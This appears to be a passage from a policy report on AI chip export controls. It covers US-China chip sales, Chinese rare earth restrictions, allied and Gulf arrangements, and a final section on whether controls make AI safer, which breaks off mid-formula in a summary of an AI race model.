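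Beijing therefore put pressure on the buyers. In July 2025, about two weeks after the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip contained a back door. Officials then discouraged purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes a push for Chinese suppliers to meet up to 80 per cent of domestic demand.

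The release of DeepSeek's V4 model in April 2026 increased demand for Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek had given Huawei's engineers early access so that they could adapt the model to the chips, but gave none to Nvidia or AMD. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 on their clouds within hours of its release. Cloud companies brought their orders forward, and the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR reportedly rose by about 20 per cent. Huawei cannot increase supply quickly. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, while TSMC needs about three for a comparable chip.

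### Lists, metals and magnets

China announced an "unreliable entity list" in May 2019, two weeks after the United States listed Huawei. The Commerce Ministry can bar a listed foreign company from trading with China, investing there or sending staff. This goes further than the American Entity List, which restricts only supplies to the listed company. The first companies listed, in 2023, were American arms makers that had little business in China. In October 2025 the ministry added TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and had found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI processor. China has suspended some of these measures until January 2027.

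China's restrictions on minerals hurt more. China produces most of the world's gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in radar, fibre optics and some chips. It began requiring export licences for both metals in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China stopped, in principle, approving exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers and tightened its checks on graphite.

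China suspended that order in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, as People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that a separate clause banning exports of any dual-use item to American military users remains in force. An American maker of phone chips can therefore apply for a gallium licence, but a maker of missile radar cannot expect one.

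Since April 2025, China has required a licence to export seven rare earth elements, including the dysprosium and terbium that keep magnets working in hot motors. In October 2025 it announced a second set of rules, which added five more elements, processing technology, and some battery materials and industrial diamonds. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that these rules were the first to cover products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as American rules do with chips.

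The Commerce Ministry's Announcement No. 61 set out how this would work, and it resembled the American system closely:

| Feature | United States | China (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of controlled content that brings a foreign product under the rules | Usually 25 per cent, but zero for some machines | 0.1 per cent |
| Foreign products made with the country's technology | Covered by the foreign direct product rule | Covered if made with Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making |
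| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Covered at 50 per cent ownership (suspended) | Covered at 50 per cent ownership (suspended) |

Under the first of these tests, a German motor worth $1,000 would need a Chinese licence to be exported from Germany if it contained $1 of listed rare earth material. The ministry would also decide case by case whether to license rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, and for AI research with possible military uses. Under these rules, a Dutch lithography machine with Chinese magnets in its motors could have needed Beijing's permission to go to Taiwan.

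Nobody knows how well China could have enforced its rule on foreign-made goods, because the rule never took effect. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan three weeks after China announced the October rules, and China suspended them for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiate a lasting trade deal (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The American suspension of the affiliates rule ends on the same day. China's suspension never covered the April 2025 licence requirement, so China can still slow magnet shipments without breaking the truce.

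### How much of the market has changed hands?

Published estimates of market share in Chinese AI chips differ too much to all measure the same thing. ABC News reports the brokerage Bernstein's estimates for 2025 and 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports Bernstein's figure for 2024 and a remark by Huang. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports the research firm IDC's count for early 2026.

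| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 2024 | 66% | not given |
| Bernstein | 2025 | about 40% | about 40% |
| IDC | January–June 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein (forecast) | 2026 | about 8% | about 50% |
| Huang | First half of 2026 | "zero" | not given |

IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped to China in the first half of 2026, down 44 per cent from a year earlier. It counted 572,000 from Huawei, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7 per cent of the market and Cambricon had 5 per cent. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included the banned B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026). Huang was probably talking about lawful sales of Nvidia's main data-centre chips, which had indeed almost stopped.

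Nvidia still has large customers in China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export freely, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. If Nvidia delivers the cards at close to that list price, these three companies will have spent more on them than Huawei expects to make from all its AI chips in 2026.

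IDC's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the shift came from Nvidia's lost shipments. They imply a market of about 2 million chips in the half-year, with 1.3 million from suppliers other than Nvidia. A year earlier Nvidia had shipped about 1.2 million. If it had shipped the same number again and its rivals had sold just as many as they did, its share would have been

1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 1.3) ≈ 48 per cent

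instead of 34. The rest of its decline from the old 95 per cent came from the growth of other suppliers. That growth also owes something to the controls, since Chinese cloud companies had little reason to put up with Huawei's software while Nvidia's best chips were on sale.

Chinese policy and American controls have together created a market for Chinese AI chips. Subsidies from 2014 to 2022 built factories but won few AI customers. The controls then pushed customers towards Chinese chipmakers, and since 2025 Beijing has kept them there by restricting imports. Ending the controls would probably not restore Nvidia's old position. He Hui of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency", and Beijing has already refused chips its companies wanted.

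### From the H20 to the H200

The United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. The 15 per cent payment that Nvidia and AMD agreed to in August produced little revenue, because Chinese officials were by then telling companies to avoid the H20.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump offered to license a much better chip, the H200, and its AMD equivalent in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the offer into a rule in January. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits are just high enough to include AMD's MI325X.

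Besides capping sales to China at half of a product's American sales, the rule requires the seller to certify that:

- exports will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network;
- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States has tested a sample from each shipment on American soil.

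The policy covers only exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip must go to the United States for testing before it goes to China. The fee announced in December is collected as a 25 per cent tariff when the chip enters the United States. Trump imposed the tariff the day before the rule took effect. It applies to a narrow group of chips "not intended for use in the United States", according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026).

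By May 2026 the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips. If all ten were allowed the full amount, they could have bought a million H200s, equal to about half the computing power that is thought to be in China.

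The orders then stalled because the two governments imposed contradictory conditions. American officials required buyers to use the chips inside China, to keep them out of Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Beijing told the same companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each later that summer.

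About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Hong Kong may be a convenient place to hold them because American export rules treat it as part of China, while Chinese customs treats it as separate from the mainland.

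Nvidia's accounts suggest a smaller number. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would have brought in $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sales, or the two people may have been wrong. Even fewer chips are known to have entered the mainland, since "several" companies with 10,000 each would have only a few tens of thousands in total. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no sales of them in its forecast.

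### The case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has valued Chinese demand for AI chips at $50 billion. He says American policy has handed that market to Huawei and has "already largely backfired". He accepts that national security comes first but thinks the United States should also "compete and grow our technology industry and maximize our exports". Nvidia spends part of its revenue on designing its next chip, so losing Chinese sales could eventually weaken the American lead that the controls are supposed to protect.

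Commerce Secretary Lutnick made the argument about software bluntly in July 2025, when he told CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". A program written for Nvidia's CUDA needs reworking before it runs well on Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Companies that use Nvidia chips therefore have a reason to keep buying them, which leaves Huawei with fewer customers to find faults in its software. Kessler defended the January rule in similar terms, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)).

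Supporters of selling chips also argue that refusing to sell China the H200 achieves little if Huawei sells something as good. Analysts told the Associated Press that Huawei's Ascend 950 series is roughly comparable with the H200 by some measures. But Epoch AI rates a 950 at about half the processing speed of an H100, and Tom's Hardware finds that the 950PR trails the H200 in computing speed and memory bandwidth.

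### The case for refusing

Opponents of the sales think that China is short of computing power and that any chip it buys eases the shortage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2026 that selling such chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Both Amodei and Huang have a commercial interest in the question, since Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips and Huang's would have profited from selling them.

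The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would add about 30 per cent to the computing power inside China, and equal roughly 70 per cent of what Epoch estimates Huawei will produce in 2026. Selling them would also undo much of what the United States achieved by restricting memory and chipmaking machines.

Opponents of sales also think the hope of keeping China dependent on American chips is out of date. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the 2025 ban, yet Beijing launched the third round of its chip fund during those purchases. If China intends to replace American chips whatever the United States does, sales only help its developers while Chinese factories catch up. Opponents also doubt that Nvidia can honestly certify that Chinese orders won't reduce the supply for American customers, because TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with closely related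 processes.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) rejects both camps' assumption that chips are a lasting chokepoint. It argues that better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware, and that putting AI to use quickly across an economy matters as much as having the best model. But Chinese buyers still pay high prices for hardware. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier.

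### What would settle it?

The two sides disagree mainly about whether an Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to the total. If it replaces one, Huawei loses revenue and China gains little extra computing power. But if Huawei can sell every chip it makes anyway, the Nvidia chip adds its full computing power to China's total without reducing Huawei's revenue.

For 2026 the evidence favours opponents of the sales, because Huawei has more orders than it can fill and its prices have risen. This could change as Huawei's output grows. Unsold Ascend chips or Ascend price cuts after large H200 imports would be good evidence that the sales hurt Huawei. The best test would compare Huawei's orders from companies that received H200s with its orders from similar companies that did not. Beijing has in effect made this comparison possible by letting some companies import the chips first,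 although it presumably chose those with the greatest need.

Beijing's rationing also weakens the case for selling. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in total for training models, and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese processors. Huawei's chips are weakest at training, but running models accounts for most of the demand. The United States would therefore supply the chips China cannot yet make, while Huawei kept most of the market.

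The graphics cards are the best evidence on the other side. Chinese companies ordered 3 million of them despite years of pressure to buy Chinese chips. Such cards are better suited to running models than to training large ones, so they compete directly with Huawei's chips. This suggests that selling China slower chips limits Huawei's growth more than selling it the H200, while giving China less computing capability.

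Evidence on software dependence will take longer to arrive. Which chips Chinese developers write for first when they have both Nvidia's and Huawei's would help show it. DeepSeek chose Huawei for V4, but its supply of Nvidia chips was uncertain and its government wanted it to succeed without them. If companies with plenty of Nvidia chips also began to write for CANN first, Lutnick's argument would be hard to defend.

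### Security measures with a price

A government can reasonably trade one security interest for another. Missiles and fighter aircraft contain rare earth magnets, so a deal that swaps chips for magnets may leave the American military better off. The Export Control Reform Act also lets BIS use controls to further foreign policy, and bargaining is part of foreign policy.

Bargaining over the controls still changes how others treat them. China learned in 2025 that retaliation works, because its October rules helped win a suspension of the affiliates rule within weeks. It now has reason to answer each new American control with a Chinese one, then offer to drop it if the United States drops its own. Chatham House calls the mixture of loosening by the President and tightening by Congress "the worst of both worlds", since companies cannot plan around either.

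Treating a control as negotiable also weakens its legal defence. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid export restrictions, except those that a state considers necessary for its essential security. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022. The United States maintains that no WTO panel may review its judgement on security, but that position is harder to defend when officials have openly described the restriction as leverage in negotiations.

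Charging for licences also raises a problem under American law. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee in connection with a licence application, and under the Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo rather than with the services the exporter used. A payment of 15 per cent of revenue has the same defect, because it rises with sales while reviewing a licence for ten thousand chips costs BIS about as much as reviewing one for a thousand.

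The US government could answer that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to the payment, and that H20s shipped directly from Taiwan were never "exported from any State". Neither answer addresses the ban on licence fees. The January 2026 tariff is easier to defend, because Congress has given the President power to tax imports that threaten national security. But the chips enter the United States only because BIS requires them to, and they owe the duty because they are about to leave. A court that looked at the tariff's effect rather than its label could still call it a tax on exports, and the government can no longer argue that the chips were never exported from a state, because they now pass through America.

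A court may never decide the question, because the obvious plaintiffs are the companies that pay, and they would be challenging the arrangement that gave them their licences.

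## What do the controls do to allies and third countries?

American export controls also affect countries that the United States does not regard as rivals. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make the machines and chips that China wants, and the United States asks them to restrict their sales. Other countries mainly want to buy chips. Since June 2026, countries that depend on American AI models have had to consider what happens if the United States cuts off their access.

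### Supplier allies

The October 2022 rules put American toolmakers at a disadvantage. Applied Materials and Lam Research had to stop supplying China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could continue wherever US law did not reach their products. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments agreed on similar controls, though they never published the agreement. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines in September.

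The United States also used its own law to pressure allies. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the permitted American content at zero for some older ASML machines going to advanced Chinese factories, so ASML needed an American licence to ship them from the Netherlands. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines a year later. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* similarly exempted countries with their own controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea or Taiwan. An ally can therefore choose which government issues the licence, but has less say over whether its companies need one.

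Allied companies have lost less business than they feared. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023 and 41 per cent in 2024, partly because Chinese factories were stocking up on machines they could still buy. The share fell to about a third in 2025. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, which had provided about 14 per cent of its revenue, but its total revenue still grew by 18 per cent in 2021, its first full year without Huawei, because other customers were waiting for the capacity.

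South Korean companies have more to lose because Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China that need American equipment. In 2023 BIS gave them open-ended permission to import it. In August 2025 BIS said it would withdraw this permission at the end of the year, then granted licences for 2026 only. The companies kept their factories, but one-year licences make it hard to plan upgrades.

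The worst dispute of 2025 involved Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars. BIS had listed its Chinese parent, Wingtech, in December 2024, and the affiliates rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of the company's major decisions. It cited poor management and denied acting under American pressure, but court papers showed that US officials had told the Dutch government in June that an exemption would probably require replacing the company's Chinese chief executive. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after the United States suspended the affiliates rule.

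Some members of Congress want to force allies to adopt matching controls. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions on key chipmaking machines. If they did not, the United States would apply its own law to their companies' products. Supporters can point to the stockpiling that occurred while allies caught up with earlier American rules. Chatham House argues that allies need a consistent position from Washington to follow, and that the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have not had one. Asking the Dutch to give up sales of older machines is awkward while the United States licenses sales of the H200 chip to China.

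Forcing foreign toolmakers to comply with the controls also gives them a reason to replace American parts. ASML could not do this quickly, because it makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, but makers of simpler equipment might.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to set terms for every country that buys AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to give the best chips to buyers "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a trade lawyers' summary. It sorted countries into three tiers:

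| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | National cap of 790 million TPP through 2027 |
| Bottom | Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | Almost none |

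At the H100's TPP of 15,832, the middle-tier cap works out as

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

over three years. OpenAI alone had access to about 34 times as much computing power at the end of 2025.

The rule allowed several ways to exceed the cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards it. A company that met American security standards could get its own allowance, which rose to about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. A government that signed an agreement with the United States could double its national cap. American cloud companies could build in middle-tier countries if they kept at least half their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

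Middle-tier governments objected to being ranked below other US partners. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle tier, including Poland, a NATO ally, so a data centre in Warsaw faced limits that one in Berlin did not. The European Commission argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. Nvidia and Oracle warned that the rule would drive customers to Chinese suppliers.

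Few middle-tier countries were likely to need 50,000 H100s by 2027, so the cap offended most of them more than it constrained them. It did constrain countries that wanted to host data centres for the rest of the world, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Under the rule, these countries at least knew what they had to do to get more chips. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS dropped the rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and allies, and the government promised a replacement whose contours "were not fully established". Buyer states then had to negotiate individually.

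### The Gulf deals

BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule while President Trump was touring the Gulf. Within days, on 15 May 2025, he and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the first big agreement after the announcement. Press reports said that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, an Emirati AI company. The Diffusion Rule, which set its caps in computing power rather than chips, would have limited the whole country to about a tenth of that number over three years.

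In return, the UAE promised to align its national security regulations with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the partnership required accepting American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

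BIS initially approved the exports through ordinary licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, each to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 counts as one B300, a full purchase by either company would total about 2 billion TPP, roughly two and a half times the old national cap.

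The UAE later got much better terms. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in force since 10 July, lets certain buyers there receive advanced chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
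- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it.

Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must consult the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser and decide within 30 days. Companies on the list remain subject to BIS's rules on end uses and listed buyers. G42 therefore cannot use its licence-free chips to give Chinese companies more computing power than the November 2026 remote-access rule allows.

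The rule gives security reasons for trusting the UAE, including its trade controls and the American export control officer stationed there. It also cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's help during a recent American military operation. The investment and military help are good reasons to reward a partner, but they are weak evidence that chips will stay where the buyer puts them.

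Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, so Humain still needs licences. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Humain plans to spend more than $100 billion on 2,200 megawatts of data-centre capacity, under similar terms for aligning with American technology policy. Its schedule therefore depends on the Commerce Department continuing to approve its orders.

### Five countries under suspicion

In November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It can add further countries to this group. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. The threat of import restrictions is unusual because a country could lose sales of furniture or clothing to the United States over smuggled chips. According to BIS's press release,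 the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

The rule's exception for American-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries lets Google equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company building an identical one has to apply and wait. BIS can justify the difference by arguing that it has more power over American companies. But a local owner could guard against diversion just as carefully and still lose customers to an American competitor that can promise an earlier opening date.

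Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the US rules. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that, in parliament on 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted American conditions on where US companies may send the chips they make in Malaysia but rejected similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere.

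The November rule controls advanced chips entering Malaysia and how data centres use them, which is a different restriction from the one Anwar was describing. His refusal does not stop BIS from applying the rule to American chips that serve Chinese customers. Malaysia could still welcome Chinese data centres that run on Huawei chips, but Huawei cannot yet make enough for its customers in China.

Singapore was mainly concerned about its reputation. Its government said that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Singapore and the United States soon agreed to follow up on arrangements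 for this access (CNA 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*).

Thailand's vice-minister for commerce told CNBC that the country was "prepared" and would examine data centres more closely because it did not want to be a transit point for chips going to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects. Ang also reports that Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in the year, in an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found unused server racks with missing chips.

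Brazil has less obvious links to the known smuggling routes. Queiroz (2026) warns in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that the rule could affect both the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centres that Brazil is encouraging through its Redata programme. The government was still assessing the impact in mid-November, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

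None of the five governments had announced retaliation by early December. They have no leverage comparable to China's rare earths, and their data-centre industries depend on American chips. It is too early to say how much investment they will lose, because that depends on how quickly BIS approves licences. A two-week wait would be a nuisance for a local operator, but it may lose its customers if the wait is nine months.

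### When the models stopped working

The order against Anthropic in June 2026 affected allies that had never had trouble buying chips. Businesses and government users abroad lost access to Fable without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that their contracts generally gave them no remedy. Customers who bought the model through a large cloud company lost access too, because the order applied to Anthropic and the cloud companies could not supply the model without Anthropic. The first exemptions went to American organisations, so close allies had to wait along with other countries.

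The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Chatham House had already advised middle powers in April to be careful about relying on AI systems they did not control.

Fable was back within three weeks, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue against dismissing the episode as an aberration. They say governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, and they point out that the United States now has a standing process for reviewing models before release. Even three weeks is a long time for a hospital or power company to be without software it depends on.

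### Can a country protect itself?

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments combine several protections rather than try to build a leading model. A government would negotiate guarantees of access, run some models on computers within its borders, keep copies of open-weight models and share larger facilities with neighbouring countries. Important organisations would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and regularly practise switching to a local model. With these measures in place, losing access to an American model would make services worse but would not stop them.

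Their estimates suggest that most of this is affordable:

| Measure | Estimated cost | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at home to run models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips |
| A model adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Another developer's open weights |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Specialists who may emigrate |

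By comparison, a cluster of 100,000 chips for training leading models costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

Spending $100 million to run AI models domestically could plausibly meet a government's needs, but not a whole economy's. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its Kimi K3 model. At about $40,000 a chip, a set of 64 costs about $2.6 million, so $100 million buys 39 sets, not counting buildings and electricity. Those might serve ministries, hospitals and a cyber-defence agency, but most private companies would still have to rent foreign models.

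Running models at home also replaces dependence on an American model with dependence on American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, most often an American one. Even so, running models at home does improve security, because a government cut off from new chips can keep using its old ones.

Countries that rely on open-weight models depend on China, whose developers make the best ones. China could stop its companies from publishing their next models, and the copies already downloaded would fall further behind each month. A Chinese model may also have hidden faults, and attackers can use the same model that a hospital keeps as a backup.

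The United States could also restrict the use of Chinese models. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering this, a group representing 179 company founders and members urged it to keep foreign open models available to American developers. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need open models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington that week. American policy could therefore threaten both sources of AI for a country that relied on American services and Chinese weights. Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to store the weights at home, with enough chips to run them, is sensible for this reason.

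Small countries can afford more computing power if they share facilities, and the EU plans four or five centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. But countries that share a centre must agree on who gets priority in a crisis, when all of them will want more computing time. They also still import the chips.

Guarantees of access would protect other countries best because nothing else preserves their access to the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, prior consultation and exemptions for allies. But the United States can change its export rules without notice, and one administration's guarantee may not bind the next. Countries with something to withhold, such as the Netherlands with ASML, can more easily insist on a guarantee than Malaysia or Brazil can.

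### The GPS precedent

Woodward and Rogoyski compare American AI models with GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. They argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

European governments paid for their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though they were American allies and could use GPS free of charge. Fear of losing GPS was only part of the reason, since they also wanted contracts for their space industry and a system under civilian control. Galileo is a more relevant case than the Russian and Chinese systems, because Russia and China would have wanted independent military navigation whatever assurances the United States gave them. Fear of losing access is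 a stronger motive with AI, because the United States has actually cut off its allies.

The comparison is much less useful for predicting whether allies will succeed. A navigation system's task is fairly stable, and a satellite that can locate a ship today can still do so in ten years. The cost of training a leading AI model, by contrast, has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, according to an estimate cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, training a leading model in three years would cost about 14 times as much as it does today. Galileo took more than 14 years to go from political approval in 2002 to its first services in 2016, and an AI programme that slow would be aiming at a standard its competitors had passed years earlier.

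Europeans could keep using GPS alongside Galileo, and phones find their position more accurately by combining signals from both systems. A country can likewise use an American model every day while keeping a local one ready, which costs much less than building a rival to the best American models.

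## Do the controls make AI safer?

The United States could stay ahead of China without AI becoming any safer. Safety here means fewer accidents (such as a medical system recommending a fatal dose), less misuse (such as terrorists designing a pathogen with a model's help), and a lower chance of people losing control of an AI system. Export controls do not change how models behave, but they could help indirectly by limiting who can build dangerous models, giving the leading developers more time, or letting governments restrict AI development later.

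### The case for the controls

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A capable model could supply the expertise such a group lacks, and developing a cure for an engineered pathogen takes much longer than releasing one.

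Export controls are more likely to stop a malicious group from training a frontier model than from running one. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, far more than a cult could buy unnoticed, but running it takes only a few. Current American rules are also poorly suited to stopping such groups because they mainly target China. A small firm in Germany can buy a server with eight H100s without a licence. Hendrycks and colleagues would require licences that identify the chips and the recipient, with exemptions for trusted companies that report every resale.

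Controls could also give leading companies more time to test their models. A company two years ahead of its rivals could spend six months testing a model and still release it first. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that in a close race, officials might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

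Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, defends the controls on different grounds. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, he argued, it could devote more talent and money to military uses and take a commanding lead. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would lead alone, perhaps for a long time, because AI systems can help build better ones. This argument is about who holds power, and it supports the claim that controls make AI safer only if the leader uses its advantage carefully.

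Hendrycks and colleagues support chip controls but oppose using them to seek a lasting monopoly. They expect a country that feared permanent domination to sabotage its rival's AI projects, probably by hacking them and in the extreme case by attacking data centres. They therefore think a very large American lead could itself be dangerous.

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, adds a reason for the controls that holds no matter who leads in AI. Governments may one day want to ban training runs above a certain size, and they could enforce a ban only if they knew where the chips were. He therefore recommends that governments enforce export controls more strictly now, even if they see no need for a ban today.

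### When does a larger lead lower the risk?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of several teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. It makes these assumptions:

- Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
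- The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the version where all teams know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the top two. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − lead, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − enmity). These two values are equal when

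Leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

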